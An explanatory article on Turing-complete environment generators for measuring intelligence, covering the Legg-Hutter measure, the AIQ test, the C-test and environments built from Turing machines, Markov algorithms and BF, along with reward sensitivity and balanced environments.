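# Turing-complete environment generators and why random programs rarely make meaningful test environments

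## What is an environment generator, and why should it be able to produce any computable environment?

An environment generator is a program that produces small artificial worlds in which an agent acts and collects rewards. The agent may be software, a robot, an animal or a person. A tester runs the agent through several of these worlds and measures its ability by the rewards it collects. Many generators vary a single kind of task. A maze program, for example, draws a new layout for every player. A few generators are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. In principle, such a generator can produce mazes, chess and any other world that a computer can simulate.

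Interest in Turing-complete generators grew out of attempts to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. A generator that writes programs at random produces mostly useless ones, so the idea soon runs into difficulty in practice, despite its theoretical appeal.

### The agent, the environment and the cycle

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives the example of a chimpanzee in front of three buttons and three cells. One of the cells contains a ball. If the chimpanzee presses the button for that cell, it gets a banana; otherwise it gets nothing. The ball then moves to a random cell, and the game continues.

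The chimpanzee is the agent, and the apparatus is the environment. In each cycle of interaction, the agent sends an action (a button press), and the environment returns a reward (a banana or nothing) and an observation (where the ball is now). The tester is looking for the difference between a chimpanzee that has worked out the rule, which earns a banana every cycle, and one that presses buttons at random, which earns one every three cycles on average.

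Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, convey the goal through rewards because instructions presuppose language, which a general test cannot do. A chimpanzee, for example, can be tested with rewards without being told the rule. Since the environment decides when to give rewards, the goal is part of the environment, and a tester who has fully specified the environment has fully specified the test. Legg and Hutter concede that a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

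In the formal version an environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible reward and observation in the next cycle, given everything that has happened so far:

$$\mu(r_k, o_k \mid h_k)$$

Here $r_k$ and $o_k$ are the reward and the observation in cycle *k*, and $h_k$ is the history, the full record of actions, rewards and observations up to that point. The agent, π, is the same kind of rule, used to choose the next action. The environment's probabilities are conditioned on the whole history, so it can react to something the agent did a thousand cycles ago. The chimpanzee's game barely uses this freedom, since its rewards depend only on the last ball and the last button.

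### What a generator adds to a list of tasks

A fixed list of hand-made test environments becomes less useful over time. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes how this usually happens. AI systems come to solve nearly everything on the list, experts write replacements, the replacements leak into later systems' training data, and eventually nobody can write harder items and still check the answers. *AutoGym* (2026), which presents a method for building training and test environments for language-model agents, adds that such environments are expensive to build and do not change once built.

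A generator can make new test items whenever the tester needs them. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents inspect and alter neural networks, does this in a limited way. It rebuilds the networks from new random seeds and shuffles their internal dimensions, so an agent gains nothing by remembering where a flaw was in an earlier release. It also has a difficulty setting that grows exponentially. In one task, the agent must trace dead neurons through 3 hidden layers at level one and 9 at level two, with the number of layers currently capped at 24.

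Hernández-Orallo's own tests go further and calculate difficulty for each item. In his C-test of the late 1990s, short programs generate letter series, and the subject continues them. Each series has a complexity that combines the length of the generating program with the logarithm of its running time. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has complexity 14. In the 2026 version, in which a language model replaces the original minimal computer, the calculated difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models. So difficulty computed in advance can predict what agents find hard, at least for series.

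A generator also lets testers estimate how well an agent would perform on tasks they haven't run. If they draw forty tasks at random from a known distribution, instead of picking them by hand, the agent's mean score describes more than those forty tasks. It estimates the agent's expected score over the whole distribution, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

None of this yet requires Turing-completeness. A maze generator can produce new mazes of any size from a known distribution, but somebody can write a program that solves mazes and does nothing else. IQ tests have the same weakness. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recall that machine learning programs could be specialised to score reasonably well on typical IQ questions, and they took this as evidence that the C-test, too, covers only a part of intelligence. New items protect a test against memorised answers but not against an agent built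 for that one kind of item. The obvious remedy is a much wider environment class, the set of environments from which the test may draw.

### Programs, and how to measure their simplicity

The widest class of environments that a computer can run is the computable ones, those for which some program calculates the probabilities in μ. Legg and Hutter considered including all environments but rejected the idea because most have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. A computable environment can still involve chance, because the program only has to calculate probabilities, such as one half for heads, even though a particular run of coin tosses is not computable.

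To produce every computable environment, a generator needs a Turing-complete language, also called a universal language. Turing machines qualify, as do most programming languages. *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010), a final-year project at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, mentions an environment whose output in cycle *i* depends on whether *i* is prime. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot produce this output indefinitely. If the agent always does the same thing, the machine must eventually repeat a pattern, but the primes never settle into one. A Turing-complete language has unlimited memory for counting, so it can describe this environment in a few lines.

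The reference machine is the universal machine or language in which the tester writes and runs the environments, for example Lisp or a Turing machine with a certain table of instructions. All universal machines can express the same environments, but an environment that has a short program on one may need a long program on another.

That matters because program length supplies the standard measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that produces it on the reference machine *U*:

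$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros, Legg and Hutter's example, has very low complexity despite its length, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random bits usually have no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, so for most strings no program is much shorter than one that writes them out in full.

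The same measure applies to environments. The chimpanzee's game needs only a random choice, a comparison and a reward, so its *K* is small. Chess has a larger *K* because its program must include the moves of every piece, the rules for check and castling, and an opponent. Changing the reference machine alters all these values by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one.

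The universal distribution gives an object *x* of complexity $K(x)$ the weight $2^{-K(x)}$, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits therefore weighs 1,024 times as much as one of 30 bits. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many computable environments, as Legg and Hutter point out in their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), and a finite total can't be spread evenly over an infinite set.

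Legg and Hutter justify making simple environments more common than complex ones by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark 58 as wrong. If intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations, the test should on average reward that preference, which it will do only if simple environments come up more often than complex ones.

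### The Legg-Hutter measure

With these pieces Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of all computable environments, subject to a restriction on rewards described below. The sum over *E* represents the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition of intelligence. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment μ under the universal distribution, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ over all cycles. Υ therefore measures the agent's performance across all these environments, with simple ones counting the most.

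The restriction is that an environment's rewards can never add up to more than 1. Without it, which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores, earning 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles and 1.0 from then on. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, but each discount rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward, which makes time preference part of each environment and keeps every *V* finite.

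A specialist scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very high *V* in one environment and a low one nearly everywhere else. Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits longer than the one for a simple guessing game. Then perfect chess adds $2^{-1000}$ times as much to Υ as perfect guessing does. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation scores far higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

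No computer can evaluate Υ, because the sum is infinite and no program computes *K* in general. To be sure that a given program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that never halt. Legg and Hutter were clear that they had written a definition and that a practical test would be a separate project.

### Coin flips in place of K

Drawing programs at random produces the weighting without having to compute *K*. Suppose the reference machine is prefix-free, which means that no complete program is the beginning of another. A toy machine might have just four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. We flip a fair coin for each bit and stop as soon as the bits form a complete program. The program 0 has probability 1/2, 10 has probability 1/4, and 110 and 111 have probability 1/8 each. In general, a program of *l* bits has probability $2^{-l}$, because each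 of *l* flips must match the corresponding bit.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test on this observation. The tester draws *N* programs, runs the agent once in each, and takes the plain average of the total rewards:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

$R_1$ is the agent's total reward in the first program drawn, $R_2$ its total in the second, and so on. The formula has no weights because short programs are already drawn more often. In 2007, Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random and then weighting each score by program length, but if coin flips generate the programs, that weighting would count length twice.

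The average now estimates a slightly different quantity, because many programs can define the same environment and the coin flips may produce any of them. If a 3-bit program and two 5-bit programs all produce the same game, its chance of selection is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16, whereas $2^{-K}$ is only 1/8. The shortest program contributes the largest single term, so environments with a short description still get a high probability. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of the theory of universal prediction, introduced this distribution for sequences, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the distribution of a universal machine's output when the machine is fed uniformly random bits. Sampling replaces an impossible calculation with an easy one, but it weights environments slightly differently and adds some statistical noise.

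### The case for a universal class

Including every computable environment reduces the designer's influence on an intelligence test. The designer of a test decides how much of it will be logic, language or visual puzzles, and Legg and Hutter observe that such decisions reflect culture, values and theoretical taste. They make the same complaint about rival proposals for testing machines, several of which don't specify exactly what the tasks should be. The set of computable environments involves no such selection, and it is the same whichever model of computation one starts from, because every model proposed so far has turned out to have the same expressive power. Legg and Hutter also note that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, so as far as anyone can tell, the set includes the world in which real agents work. The designer still has to choose the reference machine,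 which determines how much weight each environment gets.

A universal class also has no hardest member. For any program length, some environments need a longer program, so no agent can exhaust the class as AI systems have exhausted one benchmark after another. The weights in Υ limit this advantage. They add up to at most 1, so the combined contribution of all environments above a given complexity shrinks toward zero as that complexity rises. Two very capable agents that differ only on complicated tasks will therefore get almost the same score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed the definition so that complex environments count for more, and proposed an adaptive test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level.

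Another reason to include every computable environment is the hope of measuring all agents on a single scale. An IQ score places a person within a population, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that no comparable population of machines exists. Υ scores each agent without reference to any other agent's results, whether it is a random button-presser, a table-learner, a chess computer or AIXI. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want a test that covers biological and artificial systems of any ability and any speed, and a class of environments tailored to one kind of subject could hardly serve them all.

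These reasons for including every computable environment in the class do not show that a typical environment drawn from it makes a good test. A usable generator has to meet further requirements. In *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo required that a program be able to generate the environments automatically and compute their complexity, and that the environments be discriminative, meaning that agents of different ability tend to get different scores in them.

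Insa Cabrera, whose project Hernández-Orallo supervised, wrote that it is easy to define some environment class and build a generator for it, and that many game generators exist. It is harder to design a language that can express every environment and also lets a machine generate them unaided. Random programs can be generated in any programming language, he wrote, but the chance that one of them makes any sense is ridiculously small.

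## How does a Turing machine, a register machine or a Markov algorithm become an environment?

An ordinary program takes an input, produces an output and stops. An environment has to do this in every cycle and retain information from earlier cycles. General-purpose machines have no actions or rewards built in, so the designer has to specify where the action goes, which part of the output counts as the reward, when a cycle ends, and what carries over to the next one.

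Some design choices arise with any of these machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take actions and observations from finite sets of symbols. In their framework, the first reward and observation come before the first action, so the program has to run once without an action. The designer also chooses the number of actions. Insa Cabrera observes that there must be at least two and sees no way to set an upper limit in advance.

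A small game, here called the repeat game, can be used to compare the machines. The agent has two buttons, a and b, and earns a reward whenever it presses the same button as in the previous cycle. The game is trivial to play well, but the environment has to remember which button the agent pressed last.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and symbol under the head, and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

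An environment is easier to build from a Turing machine with three tapes. The tester writes the action on the input tape. The machine calculates on the work tape, then writes the reward and then the observation on the output tape. The cycle ends when the machine halts.

For the repeat game, one cell of the work tape is enough. It holds the previous action, and the table has four rows:

| Action on the input tape | Work cell | Reward | New content of the work cell |
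|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | a |
| a | b | 0 | a |
| b | a | 0 | b |
| b | b | 1 | b |

The machine finds the row that matches the two cells, writes the reward, stores the action for next time and halts. It can copy the action to the output tape as the observation.

This works only if the work tape keeps its contents from one cycle to the next. If the tester reset the cell to a before every cycle, the machine would read a every time and always reward button a. *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which proposes to define AI by the score a program earns in a test, also preserves the tape from one game to the next, so what happens in one game can affect later ones.

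A generator can draw a random Turing machine by filling in its table at random. In the layout above, each of the four rows has two possible rewards and two possible new contents for the work cell, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible tables. One of them is the repeat game, and all 256 produce an output in every cycle.

However, these machines can store only one symbol. Any task that involves counting needs a head that moves along the tape and several states to control it. A one-tape machine with two symbols and five states has a table of ten rows. Each row specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and one of six next steps (entering one of the five states or halting). That gives 24 options per row and $24^{10}$ possible tables, about 63 trillion.

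Every randomly drawn machine is valid, in that it always has a definite next step. But in about one draw in six, no row contains a halt, so the machine can't finish even its first cycle. Many other machines have a halting row but never reach it. Insa Cabrera considers raw Turing machines too general, partly because no algorithm can pick out exactly those that finish every cycle. *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* reports that an earlier version of its test shut machines down to prevent endless cycling, and it judges those shutdowns indiscriminate.

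They also remark that the world a Turing machine describes is "not very logical", although they chose the machine to describe a logical one. This can happen with random tables because the generator fills in each row separately, so what the machine does in state 3 has nothing to do with what it does in state 4. Any regularity an agent could discover has to arise by accident from how the rows interact.

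### The register machine of the C-test

A register machine keeps its data in a few registers instead of on a tape. Each register holds one value, and the program is a list of instructions such as "add one to register 1" or "go back to the start". Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used a very small register machine in 1998 to generate the letter series of the C-test. Legg and Veness describe it as having three registers, which hold one symbol each, and an alphabet that wraps round, so the letter after z is a.

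Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, his master's thesis, reproduces this series, which has a complexity of 12:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The next letter is g. Two series alternate here. The letters in odd positions run backwards (a, z, y, x), and those in even positions skip forward by two (a, c, e, g). In plain words rather than the C-test's own notation, a program for it could look like this, with both registers starting at a:

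1. Output register 1.
2. Move register 1 back one letter.
3. Output register 2.
4. Move register 2 forward two letters.
5. Go to line 1.

Nothing the subject does changes the series, so the C-test isn't interactive. It still fits the agent-and-environment scheme as a limiting case in which the letters are observations, the agent may not act until it has seen several of them, and the reward depends on its one answer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an environment passive if actions affect rewards but not observations, and note that a test built from passive environments measures sequence prediction but not planning. Legg and Veness don't consider the C-test a complete test of intelligence because it also leaves out exploration. A subject who continues a series never has to try an action to find out what it does.

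They expect that an interactive version would be easy to build by adding instructions that read from an input tape and write to an output tape. The repeat game would then take only a few lines. The program reads the action into register 1, compares it with register 2, outputs the reward, copies register 1 into register 2 and goes back to the start. In 2000, Hernández-Orallo had suggested a different change for subjects who can't understand written instructions. The examiner would present the exercises one at a time and show the right answer after each, with rewards and punishments.

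Establishing the complexity of a series for the C-test meant ruling out every less complex program for it. The complexity measure includes running time, so a program that runs forever has infinite complexity. The search can abandon a program as soon as its complexity exceeds that of the best one found so far.

This makes the search finite but long. Legg and Veness report that establishing the complexity of a 15-symbol program took over 2 trillion program runs, about what one would expect with six or seven choices for each symbol. At the same rate, a 30-symbol program would need some $4 \times 10^{24}$ runs.

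The AIQ test needs no such search, but its tester knows only the length of one program that computes an environment, not the environment's complexity. A 30-symbol program might compute the same environment as a 5-symbol one.

Even an exact complexity figure would mean less for an interactive environment than for a series. In the C-test, the subject has to discover the program behind the series, so the program's complexity is a natural measure of difficulty. In an interactive environment, the agent may not need to discover the program. The repeat game needs memory and a comparison, but an agent can play it perfectly by always pressing a. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, therefore explores weighting tasks based on the complexity of a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that does acceptably well.

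The C-test's register machine may not be Turing-complete, although Insa Cabrera mentions it as an example of a Turing-complete model. Register machines are Turing-complete if their registers can hold whole numbers of any size. If three letters are this machine's entire memory, it has only 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible contents, so every series it produces must eventually repeat, as the example above does after 52 letters. Such a machine could not keep track of the primes. A universal version would need larger registers as well as the instructions for input and output.

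### Markov algorithms

A Markov algorithm works on a string of symbols, and its program is an ordered list of rules, each of which replaces one piece of text with another. In Insa Cabrera's description, each step uses the first rule in the list whose left side occurs anywhere in the string. It replaces the leftmost occurrence with the rule's right side, and the next step starts again from the top of the list. The run ends when no rule matches, or immediately after a rule that the programmer has marked as terminating.

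His example converts binary numbers into strokes, with three rules:

1. `|0` → `0||`
2. `1` → `0|`
3. `0` → (nothing)

On the input `101`, which is five in binary, the run goes like this:

```
101
0|01        rule 2
00||1       rule 1
00||0|      rule 2
00|0|||     rule 1
000|||||    rule 1
00|||||     rule 3
0|||||      rule 3
|||||       rule 3
```

Rule 2 replaces each 1 with a 0 followed by a stroke. Rule 1 doubles a stroke whenever it moves past a 0 on its right, because each further binary digit doubles the value of those before it. Rule 3 deletes the zeros, but only when neither of the first two rules applies. Markov algorithms are Turing-complete even though they have no variables, loops or jumps.

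To make an environment, the tester writes the action into the string, lets the rules run and reads the reward and the observation from what remains. Suppose the action is the letter a, and a plus sign stands for a positive reward. Three programs of a single rule show what can happen:

| Rule | The string, step by step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a → aa | a, aa, aaa, aaaa, … | The run never ends. |
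| a → b | a, b | The run stops, but b is not a reward. |
| a → + | a, + | The run stops with a reward. |

The last rule still provides no observation. With the three symbols a, b and +, there are twelve possible right sides of one or two symbols, and only +b gives a complete answer, a reward followed by the observation b. Six of the others contain an a, so the rule can always be applied again and the program never stops. The other five stop with something missing or out of order, such as b+ or ++.

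The repeat game takes four rules:

- aa → +a
- bb → +b
- ab → −b
- ba → −a

The string contains the previous action followed by the new one. If the agent pressed a and now presses b, the string is ab, and the algorithm turns it into −b, which means a negative reward and the observation b. The tester removes the sign and appends the next action. If the next action is also b, the string becomes bb and the result is +b. The letter left over from each cycle is therefore both an observation and the environment's memory. The four rules correspond exactly to the four rows of the Turing machine's table.

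Insa Cabrera finds Markov algorithms easy to use for describing environments, and Hernández-Orallo had already used them in 2010 to encode both environments and agents. But choosing the rules at random is unreliable because, Insa Cabrera writes, many sets of rules do not produce a valid environment. They can produce rewards, observations and actions in an invalid sequence, produce no sequence at all, break off the interaction after a few cycles, or fail to terminate.

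Rules with an empty left side are an easily missed cause of endless runs in Markov algorithms. The definition allows them, and because the empty string occurs in every string, such a rule applies whenever no rule above it does. The rules below it are never used, and the run can end only through a terminating rule. If a generator tosses a coin before each symbol and finishes that side of the rule on tails, half of all left sides will be empty, and a list of four rules will contain at least one of them 15 times out of 16. The designer can forbid empty left sides, but that is a decision about the sampler that the formalism provides no guidance for.

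### BF

BF, a language by Urban Müller, reduces the Turing machine to single-character instructions. A pointer moves along a work tape, and the program can change the cell under the pointer, read into it, write from it, and loop for as long as it isn't zero. For the AIQ test, Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols, since they didn't want every environment to be deterministic. They also require a symbol that marks the end of a program, here `#`, which brings the number of instructions to ten:

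| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `,` | Read the next input symbol into the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell to the output tape |
| `[` | If the current cell is 0, skip to the matching `]` |
| `]` | Go back to the matching `[` |
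| `%` | Put a random symbol in the current cell |
| `#` | End of the program |

The cells hold whole numbers that wrap round, as the letters do in the C-test, so with five symbols, adding 1 to 4 gives 0. The input tape holds the agent's action and a history of its earlier actions. The history makes it easier for a program to react to the past and defines what happens when a program reads more than once in a cycle. The first symbol on the output tape is the reward, which the test converts to a value between −100 and +100, and the next symbol is the observation.

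Consider the program `,+.#` with five symbols. It reads the action, adds 1 and writes the result as the reward. If the conversion uses equal steps, the symbols 0 to 4 stand for rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, and the five actions pay as follows:

| Action | Cell after `+` | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 |

The agent has to find action 3 and keep choosing it. The neighbouring action 4 is the worst because the cell wraps round. The program writes no observation, but with a second full stop, `,+..#`, it would output the same symbol again as an observation. Legg and Veness also put a random bit at the front of each program that determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed. When it is, action 4 earns 100 and action 3 earns −100.

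The 13-symbol BF program `,>,[<->-]<-.#` implements the repeat game. The first comma reads the current action. If the history lists the newest actions first, the second comma reads the previous action into the next cell. The loop lowers both cells together until the second reaches 0, which leaves the difference between the two actions in the first cell. The program then subtracts 1 and writes the result. If the actions are the same, the difference is 0, and subtracting 1 wraps around to 4, the top reward. If action 3 follows action 1, the difference is 2, the program writes 1, and the agent gets −50.

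The test ends the cycle when a program tries to write more symbols than the reward and the observation require, which stops some programs that would otherwise run for ever. The loop in `+[.]#` never exits on its own because nothing inside it changes the cell, but its third attempt to write ends the cycle, after it has produced a reward and an observation. The resulting environment produces output but is useless because it never reads the action. Loops that write nothing require a step limit. Legg and Veness also delete code that has no effect, such as `+-`, `><` and the empty loop `[]`, before they run a program.

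If the generator gives all ten symbols the same probability, a raw draw has nine instructions on average before the `#`, and one draw in ten consists of the `#` alone. A program needs both a comma and a full stop to turn an action into a reward, and only a third of the draws contain both.

### The same functions, different samples

Given unlimited memory, these machines can all express the same environments, but the choice of machine greatly affects what a random generator produces. Legg and Veness want a language that is easy to sample from, so they look for one in which every program is syntactically valid and a unique symbol marks the end of a program.

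| | Does every string parse? | What marks the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | Yes, once the size of the table is fixed | The last row of the table |
| Register machine | Yes, if every jump leads to an existing line | A separate symbol or a length chosen beforehand |
| Markov algorithm | No, each rule needs exactly one arrow | A separate symbol after the last rule |
| BF | Yes, given a convention for unpaired brackets | `#` |

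A random string of letters, arrows and separators usually isn't a valid Markov algorithm, because some rule will have two arrows or none. A generator can avoid this by building the rules one at a time, with one arrow in each. A BF generator needs fewer such precautions. Legg and Veness count every BF program as valid, although many BF interpreters treat the unmatched bracket in a program such as `,].#` as an error. The claim holds if the interpreter ignores unmatched brackets or the generator never produces them.

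The end symbol makes a language prefix-free, which is required for drawing programs by coin flips. For example, anything after `,+.#` belongs to the next program. A Turing machine has no end symbol, so the generator first has to draw the number of states, and how it draws that number determines how often large machines appear.

How common an environment is depends on the length of its program in each language, which differs greatly, rather than on either property. In the small table machine, a random draw produces the repeat game once in 256 attempts. The BF version has 13 symbols, so it comes up once in $10^{13}$ attempts if all ten symbols in the alphabet are equally likely. The four Markov rules above take 24 symbols, including separators and an end mark. With an alphabet of eight (a, b, the two signs, two kinds of arrow, the separator and the end mark), their probability is $8^{-24}$,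 or about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$. Counting other programs for the same game would raise the last two probabilities somewhat, but hardly enough to close gaps this large.

Adding buttons reverses part of the order. With five buttons, the table needs 25 rows and the Markov algorithm, written the same way, needs 25 rules. The BF program doesn't change, because it compares the actions by subtraction instead of listing the pairs.

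BF has arithmetic built in, so environments that follow simple arithmetic come up often. There are 3,125 ways to assign one of five rewards to each of five actions. A machine that looks up each action in a random table produces them all equally often. In BF, `,.#`, `,+.#` and `,-.#` are among the shortest programs that use the action, while an assignment with no pattern needs a much longer program. So an agent that expects neighbouring actions to give similar rewards would have an advantage in BF environments but not in the random tables.

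The constant by which complexities can differ between two machines matters because a random generator produces environments with short programs, and the constant can be larger than the program itself. If the constant is 100 bits, switching machines can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

Legg and Veness describe the same effect for larger languages. With a reference machine like Lisp, which is built around lists, environments that lists describe compactly would dominate the test, and a developer could raise an agent's score fastest by improving how it handles those environments. Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would make environments with a logical structure more likely. A very complex machine might make bizarre environments the most likely ones. If the machine has to be complex, Legg and Veness would prefer one that resembles the real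 world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each kind of challenge turns up about as often as it does in reality. Such machines are far harder to develop, and Legg and Veness chose a very simple one for their first tests.

Legg and Veness generated 200,000 BF programs that met their criteria. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. They also read through a variety of the environments. Those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and by 30 symbols many seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them.

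## What must an environment do to reveal anything about an agent?

To reveal anything about an agent, an environment's program must keep producing output, and its rewards must depend on what the agent does. The tester does not need to understand the program. A 30-symbol BF program that no reader can follow may still separate good agents from bad ones, and an easily understood program may give every agent the same reward.

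### Valid environments

Here, an environment is valid if it returns a legal reward and a legal observation after every action and never stops early. In psychology, by contrast, a test is valid if it measures what its designers want to measure. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, give the example of a measure of social intelligence that really measures arithmetic. It would be invalid in the psychological sense even if it ran perfectly.

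A valid environment has to respond to any action the agent takes. The BF program `,[>+<]..#` reads the action into a cell and then reaches a loop that repeats until that cell is zero. The loop adds to the next cell but never changes the first. If the agent chooses action 0, the program skips the loop and writes a reward and an observation. After any other action it runs forever. A tester whose trial agent chose only action 0 would mistake this program for a valid environment. So a trial run can expose an invalid program but can't prove that a program is valid, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. The response also has to come soon enough, and Legg and Veness see little practical difference between a program that never halts and one that runs for too long.

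Many valid environments are useless for testing agents. The program `,[-]..#` reads the action, reduces the cell to zero and writes that zero twice, so every action earns the lowest reward, −100. Legg and Veness discard programs that lack a read or write instruction, but this one has both. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that on many reference machines, environments that always return the same observation and reward are highly probable.

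### Rewards that depend on the agent

A useful environment is also discriminative, meaning that it separates agents of different ability. Whether it does so depends partly on which agents take the test, since a puzzle may separate two children when two adults would both solve it fully. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start by requiring that the agent's actions can always affect its rewards, a condition on the environment alone.

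They call a deterministic environment *n-actions reward-sensitive* if the following holds for every sequence of actions $a_1 \dots a_k$ that the agent may already have taken. There is a number *m*, no larger than *n*, and there are two continuations of *m* actions each, $b_1 \dots b_m$ and $c_1 \dots c_m$, such that

$$R(a_1 \dots a_k\, b_1 \dots b_m) \neq R(a_1 \dots a_k\, c_1 \dots c_m)$$

where *R* is the sum of all rewards up to that point. Both sums contain the same first *k* rewards, so the difference must arise in the last *m* cycles. In other words, whatever the agent has done so far, it can still change its total within *n* cycles. If the environment involves chance, the definition compares expected sums instead.

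The repeat game is 1-action reward-sensitive, because at any point one button earns a reward and the other does not. If the game gave out its accumulated rewards only every tenth cycle, *n* would be 10. Without a limit on *n*, an environment could give no rewards for thousands of cycles before the agent's actions made any difference. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore want *n* to be no larger than the number of cycles in the test, and suggest making the two equal. This guarantee is weak, because in a test of 100 cycles with *n* = 100, an agent that has completed 50 cycles can be sure only that its actions will make a difference by cycle 150, which is after the test ends.

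The definition also accepts any difference, however small. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, the reward for a correct press halves every cycle. The environment stays 1-action reward-sensitive forever, but by cycle 20 a correct press earns less than two millionths of a point. They mention that a tester could require a minimum difference, such as the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward when *n* is large.

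Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected a stricter requirement, ergodicity, under which the agent can get from any state to any observation and so can always recover from a mistake. They considered it too restrictive because in many real environments some mistakes cannot be undone. They also expect ergodic environments to be easier to learn and to encourage greedier, less reflective behaviour, since a bad decision never has permanent consequences. Reward sensitivity allows irreversible mistakes, provided that the agent's actions still affect its rewards afterwards. Ergodicity does not guarantee that actions affect rewards: an environment in which the agent can walk freely between ten rooms but gets no reward in any of them is ergodic, yet a tester would learn nothing about the agent from it.

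Draughts can fail the requirement if only the result counts, because some positions are lost against a competent opponent whatever the player does, and the remaining moves can't affect the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest scoring the number of moves as well, so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25, and moves in a lost position still affect the score. Starting a new game after each loss would also satisfy the definition, because the agent could do better or worse next time, but *n* would have to cover the rest of the lost game and some or all of the next.

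### A zero point for random behaviour

If rewards are never negative, an agent can build up a large total just by acting often. In the chimpanzee's game, a fast agent that makes 3,000 random presses collects about 1,000 bananas, ten times as many as a slow agent that makes 100 presses, all correct.

Dividing by the number of cycles corrects for speed, but Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward rules this out. A total of at most 1, divided by an ever larger number of cycles, shrinks to nothing for every agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the cap and limit each single reward to the range from −1 to 1. They then call an environment *balanced* if an agent $\pi_r$ that chooses its actions at random has an expected total of zero:

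$$V_\mu^{\pi_r} = E\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) = 0$$

The chimpanzee's game becomes balanced if a correct press earns 1 and a wrong one −1/2, because random pressing then earns an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/2) = 0. Negative rewards don't have to involve punishment. For an ape, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving nothing for rewards below −1/3, one piece of fruit for rewards from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for rewards above 1/3.

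Their own worked example has a robot with three buttons, one for each of three cells. In every cycle one cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. The button for the white ball earns 1, the button for the black ball −1, and the remaining button 0. The environment picks one of four arrangements at random, each with the same probability:

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
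|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **−1/4** | **−1/4** |

A robot that always presses button 1 earns an average of 1/2 per cycle, and one that always presses button 2 or always button 3 earns −1/4. A robot that presses buttons at random earns the mean of these three values, which is 0, so the environment is balanced. It is also 1-action reward-sensitive, because the white and black balls are always under different buttons.

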